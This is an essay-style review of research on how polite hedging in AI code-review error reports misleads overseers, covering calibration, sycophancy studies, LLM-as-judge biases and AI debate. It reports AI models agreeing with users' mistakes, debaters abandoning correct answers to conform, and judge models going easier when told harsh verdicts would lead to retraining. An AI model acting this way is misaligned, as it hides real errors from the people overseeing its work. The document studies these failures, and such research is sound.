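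Reviewer A writes "might" only for findings that have a 30% chance of being real errors. Reviewer B writes "might" for those too, but also, to be polite, for 60% of the findings that have a 90% chance. B's hedged findings therefore consist of 30 that B is nearly sure of and 50 that B doubts. Of these 80 findings, 30 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.3 = 42 are real errors, so a finding that B hedges with "might" has a 52.5% chance of being real.

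The overseer knows from experience what each reviewer's wording means, but has little time and so checks only findings that are more than 60% likely to be real.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain findings | 50, of which 45 are real (90%) | 20, of which 18 are real (90%) |
| Hedged findings | 50, of which 15 are real (30%) | 80, of which 42 are real (52.5%) |
| **Checking above 60%** | | |
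| Findings checked | 50 | 20 |
| Real errors missed | 15 of 60 (25%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| **Checking above 40%** | | |
| Findings checked | 50 | 100 |
| Real errors missed | 15 of 60 (25%) | None |
| Checks wasted on false alarms | 5 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold to 40% changes nothing for A. With B, the overseer now has to check everything, which catches every error but wastes 40 checks instead of 5.

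After subtracting the effort of checking, A's reports are worth more than B's at both thresholds, even though the overseer catches more errors with B's at the lower one. An overseer who stops checking at 40% is treating the effort of each check as equal to 0.4 times the value of catching an error. Measured in caught errors, A's reports are then worth 45 − 0.4 × 50 = 25 and B's are worth 60 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. At the 60% threshold, the figures are 15 and 6. B's politeness does no harm only if the overseer would check every finding or none anyway.

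Both reviewers are perfectly calibrated, since the overseer reads B's "might" as 52.5% and 52.5% of those findings are real. B's reports are worse at discrimination, which means separating real errors from false alarms. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real error ranks above a randomly chosen false alarm, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A's wording scores 0.81 and B's scores 0.63.

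The overseer can't fix this by reading "might" as a higher probability, as people tend to do when the news is bad, because that raises the probability they assign to the doubtful findings as well as the sure ones. An overseer who is used to A could do even worse by taking B's "might" to mean 30%, and would then skip all 80 hedged findings at either threshold and miss 70% of the errors.

### Well-placed and misplaced hedges

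Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a similar difference on people. In their task, a person who can see a target pattern tells an AI worker which of 24 similar puzzle pieces to place. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 UK adults, who took the instructor's role. For each move, participants judged whether the AI had picked the right piece, then chose to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI, GPT-4.1, had picked the right piece about 36% of the time.

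Each participant saw one of five versions of the exchanges.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

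In the third version, the researchers used the answer key to place the hedges, so every hedge marked a real mistake. Participants accepted 34% of the hedged moves, compared with 59% with the description alone. They told correct moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

In the fourth version, the hedges depended on GPT-4.1's own uncertainty, which the researchers measured by asking it separately how likely each piece was to be the right one. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong moves, but about 64% of all moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have fallen on wrong moves almost as often. Acceptance dropped from 87% to 49% when a correct move was hedged, and from 57% to 41% when a wrong move was. The drop for wrong moves was not statistically significant. The drop for correct moves rests on only 13 moves, and the researchers did not test it separately.

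A hedge in the puzzle serves as a warning about the AI's own move, while a hedge in an error report weakens a warning about someone else's work. A polite "might" about a bug the AI is certain of is therefore closest to a hedge on a correct move. When the AI expressed doubt about a move that was right, many people who would otherwise have accepted the move did not.

Overseers might react less strongly to a hedged criticism than participants did to a hedged statement about a puzzle piece. Participants had no reason to read the hedges as tact and look past them, because nobody's feelings were at stake. They also had little chance to learn how much the hedges indicated about accuracy, since their choices did not affect the recorded exchanges. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance more than its stated confidence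 did. An overseer who sees the results of many checks may likewise learn to trust a reviewer's record over the reviewer's wording. With reviewer B, though, the overseer can learn from the record at most that "might" means 52.5%.

### Gentle feedback on people's own work

Courteous reviewers do more than add hedges. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "soft-sycophantic" version to acknowledge the user's perspective first and then raise any concerns very gently. They told the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful, and the "hard-sycophantic" version to agree even when the user was wrong. The baseline had no special instructions.

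In one experiment, 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They asked their assigned assistant for feedback at least twice and then submitted a revised version. Another model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without information about which assistant had helped.

| Assistant | Average words added | Average gain in quality |
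|---|---|---|
| Objective | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.8 | 0.24 |

People added about eight fewer words after gentle feedback than after objective feedback, a statistically significant difference, but the quality of their final emails did not differ significantly. Short, simple emails may not leave much room for improvement, and longer ones are not necessarily better. People may have done less in response to gentle feedback, but these measures don't show whether they ignored the gentle assistant's concerns or whether it raised fewer of them.

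In the other experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, they rated the objective assistant about 0.7 points less respectful than the soft one and about 0.5 points less satisfying. They became less confident in their own opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant, 9.7% with the hard-sycophantic one, 7.0% with the soft one and 3.6% with the baseline. The hard-sycophantic assistant was the most agreeable but did not have the lowest figure, which suggests that agreeing with people does not simply protect their confidence.

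The soft assistant's judgement changed as well as its manner. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective assistant ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the soft one 44.7%. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't say whether people were responding to agreement or tone, because their instructions didn't vary the two independently.

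### When the assistant agrees with a mistake

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied agreement more directly in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They asked 24 undergraduates to debug two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. A different chatbot helped with each program. Both chatbots received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but only one had instructions to be sycophantic. The researchers excluded flattery and face-saving from their definition of sycophancy and focused on whether the chatbot agreed with mistaken beliefs.

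The researchers measured success as a share of the improvement that fixing all the planted errors would bring. Students achieved 49% of that improvement on average with the less agreeable chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Results varied widely between students, but the difference was statistically significant. Students brought similar numbers of misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both about equally often. They spent about 47% of their working time relying on bad advice when using the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% when using the other.

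When the researchers asked about differences between the chatbots, 17 of the 24 students (71%) did not mention any sign of sycophancy. Twelve of them had noticed no difference, and five had noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations. The students were still partly aware of the difference, since they rated the less agreeable chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and thought their program had improved more with it. Several blamed their own questions for the difference.

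The feedback here omitted the finding rather than softening it. A student who looks for the problem in the wrong part of the code, and is told that this is a good insight, has no hedge to interpret. An overseer who reads that a finding "might" be real can at least ask a follow-up question about it.

A plain statement wasn't always enough either. One student told the less agreeable chatbot that the model was probably not overfitting (fitting its training data too closely to work well on new data). The chatbot corrected the student directly, but the student ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had said that overfitting was the problem. An overseer who has already decided may disregard even a clear finding.

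### Which studies isolate politeness

A fourth study, by Terranova and colleagues, suggests that overseers may disagree about whether to check a finding even when they all read its hedge only as doubt. The range of probabilities that readers heard in a typical English phrase was 23 percentage points wide. Centred on reviewer B's 52.5%, that range would run from about 41% to 64%, so an overseer who checks everything above 60% could not be sure which side of the threshold the finding was on. In the other languages, the average range was between 22 points (Italian) and 29 (Hindi).

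Readers of some languages also heard more confidence overall. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures than most others to the phrases meant to sound least confident, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures to the phrases meant to sound most confident. GPT-5 mini had written separate phrases for each language, so the phrases may explain the difference as much as the readers do. The researchers also excluded people who heard too much or too little confidence in certain test phrases, which is a normal attention check but could remove people who read a hedge as politeness.

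None of the four studies isolates politeness.

| Study | What differed | What people did | Isolates politeness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poelitz and colleagues | Whether hedges fell on wrong moves | Accepted or questioned a move | No, only uncertainty varied |
| Naveed and Fain | Tone and agreement together | Revised emails, rated the assistant | No, tone and agreement varied together |
| Bo and colleagues | Agreement with mistaken beliefs | Debugged programs | No, only agreement varied |
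| Terranova and colleagues | Wording of uncertainty | Estimated confidence | No, only uncertainty varied |

To isolate the effect of polite wording on what overseers do, researchers would give them the same true finding, worded either plainly or politely, from a reviewer who is equally sure in both cases, and record who checks the code. They would also need to include false findings, because polite wording that makes people check everything would otherwise look like a success. Bonnefon and Villejoubert's experiments partly fit this design, but they recorded people's estimates rather than their decisions.

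### When the overseer is a model

Sometimes another model filters or ranks the findings in an error report before a person sees them. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called EMBER to test how models of that time judged hedged answers. They prepared plain, emphatic and hedged versions of 2,000 answers to factual questions. The judge model saw a reference answer and had to decide whether each answer was correct, so the wording should not have mattered.

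As a judge, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain but only 73.7% when they were hedged, a drop of 19 points. Llama 3 8B dropped from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. GPT-4o's drop was only 6.6 points for correct answers from another system. Some of the hedges were much stronger than "might", such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but...", and a judge that rejects such an answer may be treating it as a refusal.

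If an AI filter treated bug findings the way GPT-4o treated those answers, it would discard about 5 of the 27 real errors that reviewer B hedges out of politeness, and the human overseer would never see them.

Human judges did much better. Nine people, in groups of three, marked 100 answers in each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that people judge the content and not the hedge. But these judges had the reference answer. The participants in the puzzle study did not, and hedges affected their decisions a great deal. Most overseers also lack a reference answer when they decide whether a finding is worth checking, and they get something like one only after they have checked.

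#### Later evidence points both ways

Hedged answers also received lower scores than confident ones in a study of job interviews. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports this for every model tested, with averages of 2.610 and 3.276. Three methods of reducing the bias narrowed the average gap in every model, but their effectiveness varied widely, and in some cases the bias remained or grew. A candidate who says "I think" may well be modest rather than unsure, so these hedges are closer to politeness hedges than the ones in EMBER's trivia answers.

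In data about images, the preference was reversed. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyses responses rated by GPT-4V, an older model that can read pictures. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The ratio was 1.85 for "appears to" but only 1.20 for "could be", which is closer in meaning to "might". "Appears to" is a natural phrase for describing a picture, so it may be more common in careful descriptions. However, the paper also reports that judge models can reward wordier, more hedged responses when the visual content stays the same.

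One possible explanation is that a judge with a reference answer treats a hedge as a failure to commit, while a judge without one treats it as a sign of care. An AI overseer deciding whether to pass on a finding about code usually has no reference answer, so EMBER's results may not predict even the direction of that overseer's bias.

It is also uncertain whether EMBER's results hold for current models, because its judges date from 2024 or earlier and no one seems to have repeated its controlled comparison on models from 2026. Larger models were generally less affected, but GPT-4o did worse on the factual questions than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. A developer can check whether a current model marks down hedged findings by testing it on findings whose truth is known.

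#### The overseer's question

The wording of the overseer's question can also change the verdict. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judge models opposite versions of the same question, such as whether an answer was truthful and whether it was not truthful. A consistent judge should say yes to one and no to the other. The table gives the share of contradictory verdicts for some of the models.

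| Judge | Truthfulness questions | Average over four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 59.5% |

The other tasks were detecting toxic text, successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and ungrammatical sentences. OpenAI's models leaned slightly towards "no" and the Llama models towards "yes". Some of the contradictions may be ordinary variation between runs, especially for models whose randomness the researchers could not turn off.

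This experiment varied the question and not the hedges in the answer, so it doesn't replicate EMBER, but it still matters for borderline findings. For example, an AI overseer that leans towards answering "no" may reject a finding that a loop "might" overrun when asked "Is this a real error?" but keep it when asked "Is this a false alarm?" At GPT-5's rate for truthfulness questions, about 11 of 200 findings would get contradictory verdicts. A developer could ask both questions and send the contradictory cases to a person.

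What AI judges are told about the consequences of their verdicts can also change those verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, three judge models assessed the same 1,520 responses, with or without a sentence about what low scores would mean for the model that wrote them. The judges were more lenient when told that low scores would lead to that model's retraining. An AI overseer that knows a harsh verdict will have consequences may therefore soften findings that the reviewer stated plainly.

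Evaluations of code may be somewhat less vulnerable. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seven of eight judge models gave lower scores when shown information about an earlier evaluation, and that the effect was weakest in code review. But Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, found that judge models remained biased when scoring code even if they had to write test cases first, though writing a test without running it does not show whether the code fails it.

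### Hedging and deference in AI debate

In a debate, AI models argue for different answers, either before a judge or among themselves until they settle on one. Each model has a reason to point out the others' mistakes, which might counter the politeness of AI reviewers. Debate works less well if judges reward a confident manner or if the debaters defer to one another.

#### Whether judges favour the confident side

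The most direct evidence comes from another part of EMBER, where judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same instruction. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct one.

| Judge | Both answers plain | Correct answer hedged, wrong answer plain | Correct answer hedged, wrong answer emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 63.4% |
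| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.3% |

All five judges made more mistakes when the correct answer was hedged, so an honest debater who hedges is at a disadvantage. However, a wrong answer given "very confidently" fooled each judge less often than one stated plainly.

These were single answers, but a debater can respond to an opponent. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models debating each other were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. That is encouraging, since a debater arguing for something it does not believe should be easier to beat. But in direct comparisons, judges tended to rate arguments that went against a debater's beliefs as higher in quality. Debaters also tended to favour positions that matched the judge's, which is a form of deference to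 the overseer. None of these results shows what happens when two debaters make the same argument with different amounts of hedging.

Debate between AIs can protect human judges from misplaced confidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. Debate led to more accurate judgements. Among people with mainstream views who began and ended with the wrong answer, the single adviser raised confidence by 20.0%, compared with 9.9% for debate. People who started out sceptical showed no such difference. An error report from one reviewer resembles the single adviser, so reading one may make a human overseer surer of a wrong verdict.

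#### Whether debaters give way to one another

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied debates between copies of Qwen3-32B, copies of Llama 3.3 70B, or one of each. In debates without a judge, each model answered a multiple-choice question, read the others' answers and had several chances to revise its own. The table compares the accuracy of the best single model with that of two debaters.

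| Test and debaters | Best single model | Debate without a judge | Debate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad knowledge (MMLU Pro)** | | | |
| Two Qwens | 66.5% | 66.6% | 71.1% |
| Two Llamas | 62.9% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| One of each | 66.5% | 65.8% | 72.3% |
| **Common sense (CommonsenseQA)** | | | |
| Two Qwens | 85.5% | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Two Llamas | 85.0% | 83.7% | 85.3% |
| One of each | 85.5% | 81.0% | 86.5% |

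Without a judge, debate lowered accuracy in five of the six cases. Adding a judge raised accuracy in all six, but the judge was always Qwen, so some of the Llama models' improvement may come from using a stronger model. Adding a third debater also raised accuracy on the knowledge test, even without a judge.

Yao and colleagues blame sycophancy. They looked at cases where the debaters disagreed at first and at least one was right. Without a judge, pairs failed to agree on the right answer in 55% to 63% of these cases on the knowledge test, and in 80% to 86% on the common-sense test. But this "disagreement collapse rate" also counts debates that ended in disagreement, including any in which one debater defended the right answer to the end.

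They also report a correlation of 0.90 between how often a debater abandoned a right answer and how sycophantic its replies were. GPT-5 mini scored sycophancy, with instructions to look for models that changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning. A debater that switched answers would tend to score high on both measures, so part of the correlation comes from how sycophancy was scored. The debaters' prompt may also have encouraged them to defer, because it described the other models' solutions as "additional advice" and included no instruction to find faults in them.

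The researchers then told the debaters how agreeable to be, on a scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Two Qwen models were least accurate on the common-sense test when both were peacemakers, but their accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9% across 45 combinations. With one model of each kind, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% across 81 combinations and was highest when both were troublemakers. With so many combinations, some of that spread is probably chance. Yao and colleagues recommend pairing a troublemaker with a peacemaker, which fits many of their results but not those for one model of each kind. Making the judge more or less agreeable had little effect.

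*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also identifies sycophantic conformity as one of three ways exchanging answers can make models reason worse. It attributes this conformity partly to training that penalises confrontation and dissent, and finds that copies of a model do better when they correct their own work separately than when they debate without guidance. This favours having reviewers write their error reports before they see anyone else's. A reviewer who spotted the loop would then have reported it before another reviewer could call the code fine.

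These debate experiments mostly track whether a model changes its answer (a verdict shift), not how it words an objection. A debater might keep the right answer but weaken "line 40 overruns" to "you may be right, though line 40 could be worth a look". Yao and colleagues' main measures would count the debater as holding its position, but a judge who marks down hedges might give the win to the other side.

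## Arguments for and against softening an error report

Reviewer B's polite hedges made its reports less useful to an overseer, but bugs could also go unfixed if programmers ignore a rude reviewer's criticism. A reviewer can soften the claim itself, be blunt throughout, or state the claim plainly and be courteous in the rest of the message.

Which policy gets the most bugs fixed depends on how often programmers understand that the reviewer is sure, and how often they then act. Suppose a reviewer is sure of 100 findings, all of them real, and programmers ignore any finding they think is doubtful. The figures below are invented.

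| Policy | Findings understood as sure | Share of those fixed | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened claim | 75 | 85% | 64 |
| Blunt throughout | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| Plain claim, courteous message | 100 | 85% | 85 |

With these figures, softened claims would do better than blunt ones only if programmers fixed more than 93% of the findings they understood. The plain claim in a courteous message does best because in the table it gets the full benefit of courtesy and is never misread. It would no longer do better than a blunt claim if programmers misread more than about 18 of the 100 findings.

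### Whether people act more on gentle criticism

Some evidence for softening comes from a 2017 study by Madaio and colleagues of pupils who tutored one another, described in *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?* (Abulimiti, Clavel and Cassell, 2023). When tutor and student had little rapport, tutors who were confident in their skills hedged more, and their students attempted and solved more problems. Since these tutors were confident, many of their hedges were probably tactful. Abulimiti and colleagues suggest that hedges may help by making a student less embarrassed about not knowing the answer.

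The study attributes the better results to the extra hedging, but confident tutors may also explain algebra better. The benefit appeared in pairs with little rapport, so it may not carry over to colleagues who know each other well. The teenagers also hedged infrequently. Abulimiti and colleagues used recordings of 24 American teenagers who taught each other algebra for five weeks, and only about one turn in seven contained a hedge.

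"Hedge" is also a broad term in this research, covering several ways of softening a remark, some of which would not harm the reader of an error report.

| Kind of softening | Example from the paper | Applied to the loop | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximator | "kind of" | "The loop kind of overruns." | Blurs the claim |
| Shield | "I think that is incorrect" | "I think the loop overruns." | Can sound like doubt |
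| Attribution to others | "everyone says you should stop smoking" | "According to the test log, the loop overruns." | Depends on how far the reader trusts the log |
| Apology | "I'm sorry but you have to do your homework" | "I'm sorry, but the loop overruns." | None |
| Indirect request | "could you pass the salt" | "Could you change `<=` to `<`?" | None |

Abulimiti and colleagues count softened claims, apologies and softened requests all as hedges. If Madaio and colleagues did the same, we can't tell from their results whether students benefited from the softened claims or from the apologies and softened requests. If it was the apologies and softened requests, the results would support making an error report courteous, but not adding "might" to its claims.

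A misunderstood hedge also does less harm in tutoring. If a student takes "I think you could subtract five" as a guess, the tutor is there to explain. An overseer who takes "the loop might overrun" as a guess may close the report and never return to it.

#### Experts who received gentle criticism

Professionals don't always act on criticism, even when it is gently worded. In late 2024, while selecting papers for its 2025 meeting, the ICLR conference used a tool built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 to check submitted peer reviews for vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and an unprofessional tone. The tool sent reviewers private suggestions, which they were free to ignore. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of these reviewers and report that 78% intended to revise their reviews and 57% did so.

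Chen and colleagues treat the difference as a gap between intention and action. But survey respondents reported only whether they had considered revising, and considering a change and deciding against it is not a failure to follow through. The respondents also seem to have been unusually willing to revise. In the conference's own randomised trial of more than 20,000 reviews, reviewers revised only about a quarter.

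Eleven people explained why they had not revised. Several found the suggestions redundant or thought their original comments were good enough. Others objected that the tool dealt only with their wording, and one cited laziness. One called the feedback "too unprofessional", but none of the published answers complained that it was harsh. On average, respondents found the feedback relevant (4.5 on a seven-point scale) but were close to neutral on whether it was constructive (3.9).

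More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (a correlation of −0.30, p = 0.037). This was the only significant one of roughly a dozen correlations between people's backgrounds and their willingness to revise, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, experienced reviewers might be stubborn, or they might have had less to fix.

The wording was already gentle and didn't vary, so the study can't show whether blunter criticism would have done worse. It does show that politeness can't make up for advice the reader thinks is useless. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which people often received supportive or optional phrasing better than directive corrections. But receiving criticism well is different from acting on it. Naveed and Fain's participants, for instance, added fewer words to their emails after gentle feedback than after objective feedback.

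#### Leaving the decision with the author

Another argument for tentative wording is that it respects the author's right to decide. The author may know something the reviewer doesn't, for example that `n` is the last index of the list. "Is `n` the length here?" invites the author to supply that fact, while "this is wrong" may start a dispute.

This is a good reason to ask a question when the reviewer is really unsure, but not to feign doubt when the reviewer can see the definition of `n`. Authors who read "might" and leave the loop alone have made their own decision, but they based it on a false estimate of how likely the error is. A softened request, such as "Could you change it before the release?", leaves them just as free to refuse, and they still know that the loop overruns.

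### The case for being blunt

The main argument for bluntness is that an overseer can't set priorities without the reviewer's actual estimate. Reviewer B's politeness could nearly triple the share of real errors that the overseer missed, and any gain in goodwill seems unlikely to make up for that.

An AI reviewer also seems to have less excuse than a colleague for softening an error report, since it has no career to protect. In Brown and Levinson's formula, the listener's power over the speaker should count for very little when the speaker is an AI.

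That argument removes the speaker's reasons for tact, but the listener still has feelings. Programmers who have spent a week on code may dislike hearing that it is bad, whether a person or a machine tells them. Naveed and Fain's participants found the objective assistant less respectful than the gentle one, even though they knew both were machines. AI developers also care about their reputations. OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from reputational harm as a goal in its October 2025 Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. A company that sells an AI code reviewer has a commercial reason to make it pleasant.

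The case for bluntness is stronger when the reader didn't write the code. If one model writes a function, another reviews it and a person decides whether to merge it, softening a bug report spares nobody's feelings and can only obscure how confident the reviewer is. The person overseeing the code is increasingly not its author, but many arguments about tone assume that they are the same person.

#### What coldness costs

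Bluntness has drawbacks when the person reading the report wrote the work it criticizes. The accuracy prompts described earlier reduced sycophancy but made most models worse at responding to what users had told them about themselves. That coldness harms a programmer who has just admitted to being overwhelmed, even if every finding is correct. It might also lead the programmer to fix fewer bugs, though none of the experiments described so far measured this for blunt AI reports.

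Asking for bluntness can also make the content less accurate. When Balani and Panda demanded brutal criticism, a model cast doubt on a real effect. Even their milder instruction to be honest removed most of the hedges from a result that was uncertain. A reviewer who is 60% sure of a bug but writes "this overruns" overstates its confidence by up to 40 percentage points. An overseer who wants the reviewer's real estimate must therefore ask it to keep its epistemic hedges, because few people would take a request for bluntness to include them.

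Harsh criticism can be just as vague as polite criticism. Chen and colleagues note that reviews of scientific papers include cursory or needlessly harsh comments that give authors little guidance. A programmer learns less from "This loop is a mess" than from "Sorry to be a pain, but the loop on line 40 reads one element past the end of the list."

### Courtesy everywhere except the claim

A reviewer can avoid most of these problems by stating the error and its likelihood plainly, and being as kind as it likes about everything else.

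- **Writing about the code.** "The loop reads past the end" describes the same bug as "you read past the end", but doesn't put the programmer at fault. It may also prevent over-reading. In Bonnefon and Villejoubert's experiment with business students, the criticisms that made "possibly" sound more certain were all addressed to "you".
- **Acknowledging effort.** Thanks for careful tests cost one sentence. They do harm if they take up so much of the report that the reader misses the finding, or if they turn into approval of the code.
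- **Giving the reason.** A programmer who reads that `n` is the length of the list can check the claim and needn't take the reviewer's word for it. Fischer and Orasanu's pilots also preferred remarks that gave a reason.
- **Offering a fix.** A fix gives the reviewer something to soften other than the claim, as in "Could you change `<=` to `<`?"

The ICLR tool had several of these habits but often left out the claim. When one reviewer wrote that a paper didn't seem suitable for the conference, the tool replied, "It would be helpful to elaborate on why you feel" that way. The reply is courteous and suggests a remedy, but the reviewer has to infer that something was wrong. It could have been equally courteous and still identified the problem, as in "This comment doesn't give a reason, so the authors can't answer it. Could you add one?" Some people who called the suggestions redundant may not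 have recognised them as criticisms, although the survey can't confirm this.

#### Whether readers still hear less confidence

Courtesy around a plain claim might still make the reviewer sound less sure or more sure. Thanks and praise might suggest that the problem is minor, as when an author skims a friendly review and misses the decisive objection. Or they might make the reader suspect that the reviewer is being tactful. The French participants who thought that a doctor was being tactful took "possibly" to mean a higher probability. A programmer who reads "Thanks for the thorough tests. I put the chance at 60%" might likewise conclude that the reviewer is really 80% sure and is trying to be nice.

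The existing evidence is encouraging but indirect. In Krifka and colleagues' five flight simulations, the better crews used slightly more polite expressions than the poor ones, but nobody asked the pilots how sure their colleagues had sounded. Fischer and Orasanu's pilots judged how effective remarks with reasons were, not how confident they sounded. None of these studies added courtesy to an otherwise unchanged claim and measured how confident it sounded to readers.

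Researchers could test this with the four comments about the loop at the start of this subject, showing each reader one version and asking how likely the reviewer thinks the bug is. If readers give the same figure for the sure reviewer's plain and courteous comments, courtesy hasn't obscured that reviewer's confidence. If they give the same figure for the two unsure comments, they aren't mistaking the reviewer's doubt for tact. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 250 readers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Researchers should also record whether readers check the code, since a reader could understand how likely the reviewer thinks the bug is and still set the report aside.

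Until someone runs such a test, the best-supported policy is to put courtesy around the claim rather than in it, mainly because the alternatives have known faults. Softening the claim itself inevitably mixes tact with doubt, and bluntness loses any benefit courtesy has.

### When softening becomes sycophancy

A reviewer also needs to know when kindness has gone too far. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose counting a reply as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions.

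1. The user gives a cue by expressing a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves, either openly or by implication.
2. The reply shifts towards the cue, for instance by agreeing, by praising without grounds or by leaving out a correction. A polite or friendly tone is not enough.
3. The shift makes the reply materially worse as a guide to the truth. It may get facts wrong, accept a bad premise, misstate uncertainty, abandon independent judgement, or omit a correction or a relevant alternative.

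The table applies the rule to a reviewer who starts out 95% sure that the loop overruns.

| User's message | Reviewer's reply | Cue | Shift | Loss | Sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure this loop is fine." | "Thanks for the thorough tests. The loop reads one element past the end of the list." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "I'm sure this loop is fine." | "The loop might be worth another look." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
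| "I'm sure this loop is fine." | "Agreed, the loop is fine." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "`n` is the last index. See line 12." | "You're right, so the loop is correct." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Please review this code." | "The loop might be worth another look." | No | No | – | No |

The rule handles the first and fourth rows well. Thanking the user isn't sycophancy, and neither is changing an assessment in response to good evidence, although a simple flip rate would count the fourth reply against the reviewer.

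The second and last rows contain the same reply and leave the overseer equally misinformed, but only the reply in the second row is sycophantic, because the user in the last row gave no cue. This distinction makes sense because sycophancy is about pleasing someone in particular, but it means that a model that softens everything out of habit, as Zhao and Hawkins's models tended to, could pass a sycophancy test and still write misleading reports.

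The last row is also open to dispute. Li and colleagues allow cues to be implicit. In one of their examples, the cue is a ChatGPT user's unstated assumption that several of their interviews were strong. By that standard, submitting code for review might imply a belief that it works, and nearly every request would contain a cue.

Annotators agreed least on this condition, the cue. Three of them applied the rule to 48 items, and Li and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.46 for the cue, 0.64 for the shift, 0.72 for the loss and 0.67 for the final verdict. Researchers often treat 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Alpha can also be low when nearly every item has the same answer, so if most items contained a cue, the 0.46 may overstate the disagreement.

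A more serious difficulty for error reports is that the second row depends on the reviewer being 95% sure. If the reviewer were only 50% sure, "might" would be honest, and an annotator who sees only the conversation can't tell how sure the reviewer was. One of Li and colleagues' own examples has this problem. A user complains that an advisor is overreacting and asks whether an introduction is clear enough for a top conference. The reply they approve of praises the introduction and adds that "it may still be worthwhile to review" whether it motivates the problem. They regard this as appropriate uncertainty, which is correct if the model can't judge the introduction. But if the model has concluded that the introduction is unclear, the reply conceals that conclusion by only suggesting a review.

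A tester applying the rule to softened bug reports would therefore need to get the reviewer's estimate from somewhere other than the reply. One way is to submit the same code with and without the user's cue, as in the experiment proposed earlier, and see whether the stated confidence changes.

Li and colleagues also grade the severity of a sycophantic reply by how much it distorts the truth and what consequences it could have. "The loop might be worth another look" distorts less than "the loop is fine", but could still have grave consequences if the loop handles passwords. Their lowest grade includes soft framing and "tone bias", which is awkward because tone alone isn't supposed to satisfy the second condition. A tester would need to decide in advance whether "might" counts as tone or as a change in stated confidence. In an error report, it should count as a change in confidence whenever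 the reviewer is sure.

Li and colleagues discuss three objections to their rule. Some researchers would define sycophancy by factual errors, which are easier to verify. But "the loop might be worth another look" contains no false statement, so a test of accuracy would miss it. Others would count all behaviour that pleases the user, so as not to rule out interesting cases too early. That definition would also include reviewers who are roundabout but leave the finding clear. Others think each field needs its own definition. Li and colleagues accept that standards may differ between fields, and code review could have a fairly strict standard, since people can often confirm a bug by running the code.

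### What developers ask of their models

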